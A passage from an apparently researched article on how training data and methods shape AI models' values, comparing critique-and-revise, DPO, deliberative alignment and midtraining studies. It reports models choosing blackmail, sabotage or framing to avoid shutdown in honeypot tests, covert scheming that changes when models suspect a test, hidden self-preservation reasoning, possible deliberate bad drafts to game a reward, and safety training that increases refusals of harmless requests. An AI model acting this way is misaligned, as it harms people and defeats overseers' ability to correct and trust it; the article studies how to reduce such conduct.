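If the reviser makes a mistake, subtracting the draft from the revision removes what the two have in common and leaves the mistake, which then makes up a larger share of what the model learns. The mistake is also labeled as an improvement.

The DPO stage in the replication used different pairs, but these could not be relied on to remove the fault either. Both answers in each pair came from the model that had already learned from the emojis. If both ended in a loop, the comparison gave DPO little signal against looping. If only one did, GPT-4o could still prefer it, because it was judging which answer was less harmful, not which was tidier.

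A preference pair can correct for the reviser's mistake if the flawed revision is the rejected answer and a corrected copy is the preferred one. But DPO can lower the probability of both texts when they are this similar, so SFT on the corrected copy may be safer.

### What developers can do with the history

Repeated emojis are easy to find in the final answers alone. Other faults, such as the change made for imaginary children in the grocery example, are visible only in the critique.

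Developers who keep the drafts can audit the reviser by counting how often it spoils a good answer, which they can't do with the final answers alone. They can also compare error rates between principles. If one principle is harmful, they can redo the revisions only for the prompts where it was used. When one of 16 principles is drawn at random in each of four rounds, any given principle affects about 23% of prompts, or roughly 41,600 of the 182,831 red-team prompts in Constitutional AI. For each of these, developers could restart from the last version before the harmful principle was used. Without a record of the principles, they would have to redo or inspect everything.

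The history also lets developers keep a draft when the revision is no better. Tianzhu Zhang tested a selector that decides from the draft alone whether to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with the drafts, 72.3% when every draft was revised, and 86.0% with the selector. Another model's selector rejected revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory. Developers building a training set have an easier task because they can compare both texts before choosing. The reviser should not be the only judge, given the self-bias that Xu and colleagues found.

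In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and train the model on the revision history. Their model writes a draft, critiques it against principles in its prompt, decides whether to keep or revise it, and gives a final answer. It learns this format through SFT on examples with critiques and revisions by GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning improves its reasoning. Because the reward compares the final answer with the draft, the model could learn to write bad drafts on purpose. To prevent this, a second comparison checks the draft against the original model's answer.

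Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, compared the new model's answers with those of a Constitutional AI version of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. On principles absent from training, it preferred the new model's answers about 77% of the time. It still preferred them when both models had the principles in their prompts, though only 59% of the time on financial questions. These results don't show how much keeping drafts and critiques helped, because the new model had also practised following whatever principles its prompt contained, while the Constitutional AI model had learned a fixed set. The new model also writes much more text, and it revised over 90% of its drafts on the test prompts. Users can compare each critique with the change that followed, but Bell and colleagues cannot rule out that the model's final answers depart from its written reasoning.

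## Can reasons in the answer make up for what was discarded?

Bell and colleagues kept the critique by training their model to write one before it answers. A simpler remedy is to put the missing information into the revised answer. A reviser could tell the user who wants to quit a job and write a novel, "I could just wish you luck, but then you might not hear that few first novels earn enough to live on. How much that matters depends on your savings, which I don't know." This answer includes the rejected option, the reason it is worse and the reviser's uncertainty about how much that reason matters.

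Stated reasons can also help show which value led to an answer. In the earlier calculation, a candid, short answer did not show whether the reviser valued candour or brevity. Suppose the answer also says that the user should know the main risk before deciding. If a reviser who values candour would include that sentence with probability 0.8, and one who values brevity would include it with probability 0.2, then a single answer containing it raises the probability of candour from 0.5 to 0.8. Seeing the evasive draft alongside the revision raised it only to 0.64. But this works only if the reviser gives its real reason. If both kinds of reviser would include the sentence equally often because it sounds good, it provides no evidence about which value the reviser holds.

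### Correct actions with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested how much such reasons matter, using fictional situations they call honeypots. Each gives a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the best-known one, the model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of the engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over these three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

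Nearly all of that model's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in these unfamiliar situations it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They first tried SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of Claude in similar situations, after an AI judge had checked that the assistant resisted the temptation in each one. Although the demonstrations were correct and closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, probably because that model was also bad at evaluating such situations.

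Next they added an instruction to the prompt when generating the answers and removed it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, and act openly within established rules even if the model found them unjust. The actions in the transcripts were as correct as before, but the answers now included more reasoning about ethics. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The pattern held when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

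The first set of answers included some reasons. In one published example, an AI that assesses damage to boats discusses its goals and a rival system's faults at length, then declines to sabotage the rival because that "would compromise my integrity". In an example written with the added instruction, the AI lists its obligations, calls the measure of its performance inadequate and decides to object through proper channels. Both datasets therefore contain ethical reasoning, but in different amounts.

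The third dataset looked very different from the test, because in it a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result of about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
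| Honeypots, correct actions with more ethical reasoning (30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots alone can hide misbehaviour that remains in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

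### How Anthropic made the advice data

The pipeline had six steps:

1. Break Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by cutting background that a real user would not give.
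5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Without step 4, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

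A published example that Kutasov and colleagues chose at random contains most of what a critique could have supplied. A security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The current limit is 10% of network capacity, and the architect suggests 20% or 25%. Claude declines to recommend a number because it doesn't know the grid well enough and the decision should involve more people. It explains why a single limit may be the wrong approach, proposes several levels of approval instead, and asks what caused an earlier blackout. A model trained on this answer can learn which options Claude rejected, why, and what remained uncertain.

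### Was it the reasons or the quality?

Removing step 6 amounts to training on the drafts instead of the revised answers. In both cases the student never saw a critique or a draft paired with its revision, so the whole improvement from 19% to about 1% came from the text of the final answers. This is the best evidence that revised answers can be enough. The set-up also suited SFT, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the drafts and was the model being trained. As the example of the novel showed, SFT on a revision makes a model's usual answer less likely even if that answer isn't in the data.

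The experiment does not show that the discarded material is worthless. None of the training runs used preference pairs or soft targets, so either might have reached the same result with less data. The rate was also already about 1%, so this test could show almost no further improvement.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because Claude could improve the advice, the tone and the fit with the constitution when it rewrote an answer. A direct test would remove the explanations from the rewritten answers, leave the recommendations unchanged, and train a second model on the result. For the honeypots, sets with equal numbers of transcripts may still differ in length, and the added instruction may have changed more than the amount of ethical reasoning.

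Adding an instruction was enough to produce good training data for the honeypots, but not for the advice. Step 5 added one for the advice too, and the rate stayed at 19% until Claude rewrote the answers. The two instructions were different, which may explain the different results. Alternatively, advice may have to be better to change a model's own conduct, because the student has to apply it to a different kind of task.

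All the reasons in these datasets were in text that a user would see. Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking, the separate reasoning a model can write before its answer. The results therefore concern explanations in the answer and don't show what training on private reasoning would do.

One variation put the rejected alternative into the training prompts by including an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals". The answers were still well behaved, and training on them reduced misbehaviour further. A good answer to such a prompt shows what the model should refuse to do, which a good answer to a neutral prompt may not.

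Other changes also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to harmlessness training, honeypot scores improved somewhat faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate. In a smaller model, the benefits of those documents and of high-quality SFT lasted through later reinforcement learning.

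### Training on the critique itself

An explanation written for a user differs from a critique of the draft. If the draft hides the main risk, a critique can identify that flaw, but the revised answer can only include the risk. Two studies trained models directly on critiques, but neither study was about values.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question $x$ and a possibly wrong answer $y$, and trained it to write a critique $c$ of the answer by maximising $\log P(c \mid x, y)$. After training, the model answered questions without writing critiques. The table gives the average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests after training on 50,000 examples of each kind.

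| Training target | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 |
| Original answers, more than half of them wrong | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| New answers by GPT-4o | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 57.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same teacher wrote both sets. Length explains little of the gap, since shorter critiques still gave 55.2. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0, slightly better than the result from GPT-4o's answers. About 20% of the critiques in a sample of 50 contained errors, so critiques don't have to be perfect to be useful.

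Combining critiques with good answers did not help. When Wang and colleagues added 50,000 high-quality worked solutions to the critiques, the average score fell from 57.1 to 54.8. Training on the critiques first and then on the solutions lowered it to 51.6. A developer who adds critiques to a set of revised answers could find that the two conflict in a similar way.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more closely what a correction leaves out. Four models acted as customer service agents for an airline and a shop, and as buyers in a simulated online store. An expert model reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each mistake. The researchers varied what the student model saw and what it learned to write. The figures below are averages over the four models and two test environments.

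| Training target after a mistake | Mistake shown to the student? | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 42.8% |
| Corrected action | No | 51.2% |
| Corrected action | Yes | 52.5% |
| Critique | Yes | 57.4% |
| Critique, then corrected action | Yes | 59.5% |

Showing the mistake added only about one point, while replacing the correction with a critique added another five. Critiques beat corrections for every model in both environments, though much of the average gap comes from one combination of model and environment, where the gap was 17.7 points. In a critique-and-revise pipeline, the equivalent would be to put the draft in the prompt and train on the critique. If the result carries over, keeping the drafts for SFT would help little without the critiques. A critique may also reveal the right action, so students trained only on critiques could still have learned some of the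 corrections.

The expert in this study knew more than most revisers do, because it could see the correct actions and the marking criteria. When it could not see them, the three smaller students' completion rates in the customer service test fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and two of the three did worse than students trained on plain corrections from the informed expert. A written principle gives a reviser some guidance, but much less than an answer key. The benefit was also smaller when the largest model critiqued itself, with gains of 2.7 and 1.4 points over corrected actions.

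### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

A third option is to train on reasoning that refers to the rules, as Guan and colleagues did for OpenAI's o1 models in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI objected that Constitutional AI uses its principles only to produce training labels, so knowledge of the principles is "lost to the model".

In deliberative alignment, developers put the relevant safety rules into a reasoning model's prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer. The developers delete the rules from the prompt, filter the examples with a reward model, and run SFT on the reasoning and the answer together. They then use reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the rules. Because the reasoning comes first, the trained model learns to predict the answer from it. In an ordinary revised answer, the explanation often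 follows the decision, as in the power-grid example, where Claude first declined to give a number and then explained why.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other companies' models at resisting attacks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, but the models differed in many ways besides safety training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares the same models before and after training. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about principles against covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

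The improvement was smaller on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which ran the evaluations, describes rare cases in which a model reasoned about the principles and acted covertly anyway. In a few of these, the model made up new principles. After further training on other skills, o4-mini's rate rose slightly, to 0.8%, and the model began to treat the principles more like suggestions. These comparisons measure the whole method, so they don't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answers that came with it.

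Smaller models can learn to reason about rules without reliably following them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six student models on safety reasoning from seven teachers. The students adopted the teachers' reasoning style but kept some of the original models' unsafe behaviour. In the example they analyse, the trained student's token probabilities were closer to the original model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones. With eight answers sampled per harmful prompt, many prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time.

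### Principles from people's own reasons

People's reasons can also help earlier in the process, when developers choose the principles. In an example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't speak that language and asks for English. In the other, it says it doesn't know the two strange words and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the second reply and explained in a note that the first was a little snarky and seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice could conclude that people want more detail, because the second reply is also longer and more detailed.

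The paper's method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to turn such notes into general principles. It groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the summaries that best predict the annotators' choices. Half of the final constitution comes instead from general statements people wrote about how AI should behave. In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred this constitution for their own use to one inferred from preferences without reasons.

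The researchers then used each constitution to train a copy of Mistral-7B. On 100 red-team prompts, 11% of answers from the model trained with the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model. The annotators' reasons probably contributed little to this difference. Safety-related words appear in only 2.5% of their notes but in 10.7% of the general statements, so those statements are the likelier cause.

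### Does a model act on the reasons it gives?

A model trained on well-argued answers may learn to recite arguments that have no effect on its choices. The training could still be worthwhile, because reasons can change how a model behaves without appearing in its answers. Models trained on critiques, for example, improved even though they wrote no critiques when tested. But users and developers can't rely on a stated reason to predict what the model will do next if that reason has no influence on its choice.

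For refusals, the choice often seems to come before the reasons. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models. A simple classifier could use a model's hidden state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. About 74% of the passages that seemed to weigh refusing against helping came when the outcome was already nearly certain. Existing safety training methods, including those meant to encourage deliberation, mostly made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

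Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision isn't necessarily bad, because some requests are easy to judge. A model may also have absorbed good reasons in training and no longer need to work through them. But that would not explain why reasoning did not improve the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in any of the four models.

In harder dilemmas, only some stated reasons affect what a model chooses. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had four models reason about the blackmail scenario. They removed a sentence, let the model continue from that point, and repeated this until the idea no longer came back. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

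Macar and colleagues also tried adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect. Sentences the model itself produced when they resampled its reasoning had a much larger effect, and some types stopped the blackmail completely. A reason may therefore need to fit a model's own line of thought to change the outcome. If the same is true in training, which this experiment did not test, reasons that a different model wrote may be less useful to the student.

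OpenAI's work on covert actions also shows that written reasoning can affect behaviour, though the reason that mattered was not one the developers wanted. o3 took covert actions more often when researchers removed from its reasoning the thought that the situation might be a test, and less often when they added it. Training had made such thoughts more frequent, from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3, so part of the improvement may disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.

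Visible answers can be less reliable than private reasoning. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested whether AI agents act to preserve themselves. A separate judge found self-preservation in 14–20% of cases, depending on the model, when the agent rejected its own survival as a consideration in its reasoning, and in 59–73% when it weighed survival and did not reject it. This is a correlation, so it doesn't contradict the experiment by Macar and colleagues. In 35 cases of self-preservation, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17. Someone who collected only the final answers would have missed the main reason in the other 18.

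Models can learn to describe themselves more accurately. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a model to explain its answers to one set of questions while also teaching it new behaviour on nonsense questions. Its explanations followed the change, describing its behaviour on unseen nonsense questions with 79.8% accuracy, although it had not been trained to explain answers of that kind. But Kutasov and colleagues found that after their models learned about the constitution from documents, they still gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

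*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) directly trains models to respond consistently with the rules they state. In one of the paper's examples of inconsistency, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct says it won't produce discriminatory content, then writes an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. The method asks a model for its rule about a type of request and, separately, for its response to one such request. A panel of AI judges scores how well the two agree, and reinforcement learning rewards agreement.

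Developers can use this training to change either the rule or the behaviour. When Pres and colleagues changed the rules to fit the behaviour, another model's success at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they changed the behaviour to fit the rules, the failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without many more refusals of harmless ones. SFT on revised answers, by contrast, scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for giving a good reason in one answer and ignoring it in the next.

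## Which training signals make values carry over to new situations?

A model can state a rule, follow it on familiar requests and still fail to apply it in a situation unlike any in its training data. Researchers test for this in several ways, and the answer depends a good deal on the test.

### Measuring a model's values

The simplest test asks a model for its opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put together 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging over all the questions on topic $T$ gives a probability $v(T)_s$ for each stance $s$. The effect of a training stage is then

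$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

This test counts both an answer that weighs both sides and a refusal to discuss the topic as neutral. It also measures only what a model says. A balanced opinion on immigration doesn't show how the model would act when processing visa applications.

Value rankings compare values with one another. Each query favours one value over another, a judge scores how far the response serves each, and the Bradley–Terry model turns many such comparisons into one score per value. The scores are relative, so they would stay the same if every value weakened equally. A single habit can also change many scores at once. If a model starts to refuse less, every value that its refusals served will drop in the ranking.

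Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measure how training on one value changes a model's support for another. They generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values from a set of 66, drawn from Anthropic's constitution, recommend different actions. Let $a$ be the model's average score for acting on value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ its score afterwards. Then

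$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap, so $G = 0.5$. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives $-0.5$. Each scenario spells out a dilemma and gives two possible actions, but an assistant at work often has to notice the dilemma first.

In tests of behaviour, such as the blackmail scenario, the model comes across the temptation while doing a task. These tests come closest to measuring what developers want to know, but the situations are contrived and models sometimes identify them as possible tests. The tests also become uninformative once the rate of misbehaviour is near zero.

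Models that state similar opinions can behave very differently. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained two models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. In conversation, both models endorsed the charter at about the same rate. When the charter required a more expensive crew, one model chose that crew 90% of the time and the other 13%. Their training differed only in 2% of the examples in the last stage.

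### SFT sets stances early

Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured their stances throughout training. They used two datasets meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers.

In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. SFT on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models learned the stances in their training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

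The shift towards neutrality was essentially complete after 9% of training. The researchers saved a WildChat model only every 500 steps out of roughly 6,000, so they could not have detected the shift much earlier, and it may have happened faster.

Revised answers are rarely the only SFT data. Constitutional AI, for example, mixed its revisions with ordinary helpful answers. On topics the revisions didn't cover, those ordinary answers probably shaped the model's stances more than any principle in the constitution did.

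A similar pattern appears in a commercial model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this to other model families. They also report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* that removing undesirable examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who discards the worst revised answers may therefore remove less of a bad trait than expected.

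### When preference pairs change values

Bhatia and colleagues next applied three preference methods to the models they had trained with SFT: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model against a reward model. SimPO drops DPO's reference model and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

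The paper reports "minimal to no value drift" on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In its table of results for abortion, immigration and climate change, most shifts are below 0.15, but the largest, 0.27 for support for climate action under SimPO, is hardly minimal. Neutral answers on climate fell by 0.24 in the same run, about as much as SFT on WildChat had raised them in the smaller Llama model.

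They attribute the small shifts to preferred and rejected answers that expressed similar values and differed mostly in style, such as length and tone. This fits how DPO works, because whatever the two answers share largely cancels out.

To test the explanation, the researchers built pairs of answers that deliberately differed in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

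| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

When the difference in values was clear, DPO could override what SFT had taught. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and moves it only part of the way towards others. The abortion results don't fit this conclusion well, because the probability of the model expressing opposition rose by 0.90, so it was at most 0.10 before.

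They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more change. But DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for a good part of DPO's lead.

PPO also learns only from answers the model writes itself, so a model that nearly always gives neutral answers offers few opposing ones to reward. A model first trained on Alpaca took sides more often, and its results support this explanation. When opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and DPO by 0.26. On progressive economic policies, the increases were 0.54 and 0.31. (The paper prints the same magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model, so one set is probably a copying error.) PPO's stability in the table above is therefore not a general property of the method.

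### What this implies for drafts and revisions

A reviser changes a draft because a principle calls for it, so a draft and its revision should differ in values more often than two answers ranked for general quality. The wifi draft and its revision differ as much as the artificial pairs do, but the last two revisions in the grocery-store example differ much less.

Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained with DPO would learn much more about values from the wifi pair than from the late grocery pair. A developer who has kept the drafts could score both texts in each pair for the intended value and use only the pairs whose scores differ clearly. This would also remove some of the near-identical pairs that can make DPO lower the probability of both answers.

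The artificial pairs covered the same 11 topics as the test questions, so the large shift shows that DPO can change a model's values on topics in its training data. The experiment did not test whether the change would spread to topics the pairs never mention.

### How DPO lowered safety values in Olmo 3

Preference training can also change values that nobody set out to teach. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training stages. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

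The researchers could predict much of the change under DPO from the data alone. They compared the model's internal activations $h$ on the preferred and rejected answers, and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction $d_v$ associated with each value $v$. Averaged over $N$ pairs, this gives

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(y_c^{(i)}) - h(y_r^{(i)})\big) \cdot d_v$$

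The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. But most of the actual change came from the model refusing less often, and Sun and colleagues think the method probably just detected this tendency. The model may have helped with more harmful requests, refused fewer harmless ones, or both.

This is compatible with the small shifts that Bhatia and colleagues found with ordinary preference data, because a model can keep its opinion on immigration and still become more willing to answer dangerous questions. The preference pairs also differed, since many of Olmo 3's were delta learning pairs, where DPO can amplify any average difference between the two models that wrote the answers.

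Pairs of drafts and revisions from red-team prompts would probably have the opposite effect and risk too much refusal, because the revision usually declines where the draft helps. In Constitutional AI, the revisions scored lower on helpfulness than the drafts, so DPO on such pairs could make a model less helpful with harmless requests too. Sun and colleagues' method might give an early warning, but it requires the rejected answers.

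### When the same answers teach different values

The same final answers can fit more than one value, such as "avoid helping people do harm" and "refuse whatever sounds dangerous". *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an experiment that tested whether two models could learn different values from exactly the same answers.

The fine-tuning data consisted of conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". These choices could come from a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or a taste in cheese that reflects no wider value.

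Before this fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different sets of synthetic documents, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining. Each set discussed a different model spec, a written description of how a model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to support for America.

Both models then learned from the same cheese conversations. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the answers in those conversations also contributed.

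In Jeon and colleagues' framework, the documents supply the prior by making one explanation more plausible before the model is trained on any answers. Training on the answers then teaches the model to act on that explanation. The documents can therefore supply the principle that a critique-and-revise pipeline leaves out, without adding it to the revised answers.

Li and colleagues also tested behaviour in a scenario where a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations without tools. Midtraining on a spec about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning, cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning, but without midtraining, left the rates at 48%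 and 14%.

Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for results similar to plain fine-tuning, to about a fortieth as much on Qwen2.5-32B and about a sixtieth on Qwen3-32B. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents used in midtraining. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on answers with reasoning did about as well as midtraining at the largest data sizes, where both approaches came close to zero.

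Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, Google DeepMind adapted the approach to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model first on documents about its intended traits and then on conversations that displayed them. They credit the conversations with making the traits hold outside the training situations. Demonstrations can therefore help values carry over to new situations, at least after documents have explained what the demonstrations are meant to show.

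### A few clear examples can outweigh thousands of ambiguous ones

Baines and colleagues tested how robust this effect is. In their fictional shipping world, a model can assign crews by following the charter's rules or by choosing the cheapest option. They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents favouring one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same answer.

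On new cases where the motives conflicted, each model mostly followed its documents. The charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive lowered these rates to 13% and 46%, respectively.

Baines and colleagues regard this as a weakness of midtraining, but an ideal learner might also have changed its mind about the demonstrator's motive. The other 8,028 examples provide no evidence about which motive is right. Suppose a profit-seeker would choose the cheapest crew in a conflict case with probability 0.88, and a charter-follower would do so with probability 0.12. Each time the demonstrator chooses the cheapest crew in a conflict case, the odds that it is a profit-seeker are multiplied by about 7.3, so five such choices multiply the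 odds by about 21,000.

For revised answers, this makes the choice of prompts more important than the number of answers. A few hundred prompts that distinguish the intended value from other values could affect what the model learns more than many thousands that don't. But a reviser that makes the same mistake on 2% of prompts could do a lot of damage if those are the prompts that distinguish between values. Inconsistent mistakes would probably do less damage. When Baines and colleagues had 10% of examples support each motive and left the rest ambiguous, both motives weakened, but neither replaced the other.

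The charter experiment also tested transfer to rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed, since the examples covered only five of the seven clauses described in the charter documents. The documents increased how often GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, but the rate for the smaller Gemma 3 27B rose only from 26% to 37%. Replacing the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions reduced the benefit in both models.

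In a second setting, an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on. Most of these experiments used a single run per condition, and both settings are much simpler than ordinary moral questions. Still, the results suggest that describing a value is a weak substitute for giving answers that show it in use.

### Is the model's own text more important than rejected answers?

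Reinforcement learning differs from SFT on revised answers in two ways that are easy to confuse. The model learns from answers it has just written, and it learns from bad answers as well as good ones.

In its basic form, reinforcement learning moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward. Answers with below-average rewards become less likely, so the model also learns from bad answers. But the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own answers is always zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The baseline therefore doesn't change the average update and only makes individual updates less noisy.

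Suppose the reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. With $b = 0$, rejected answers contribute nothing to the update, so the method amounts to SFT on the model's own acceptable answers. On average, this moves the model in exactly the same direction as a version that also penalises rejected answers.

In the example about quitting a job to write a novel, the model gives probability 0.1 to naming the risk (A), 0.85 to praise (B) and 0.05 to asking about savings (C). A judge accepts A and C. The table compares the first update to each logit with the update from SFT on a revised answer.

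| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the revised answer A | +0.90 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| Own answers, accepted ones only | +0.09 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| Own answers, rejected ones penalised too | +0.09 | −0.13 | +0.04 |

Training on the model's own answers, with or without penalties, makes the sensible question C more likely, while SFT on the revised answer makes it less likely. Training on its own text also keeps the model closer to the original. If developers sample many answers from the original model, remove those that give praise, and run SFT on the rest until it converges, the model gives A with probability 0.67 and C with probability 0.33. The KL divergence from the original is then 1.90, the smallest for any distribution without praise, compared with 2.30 for always giving A.

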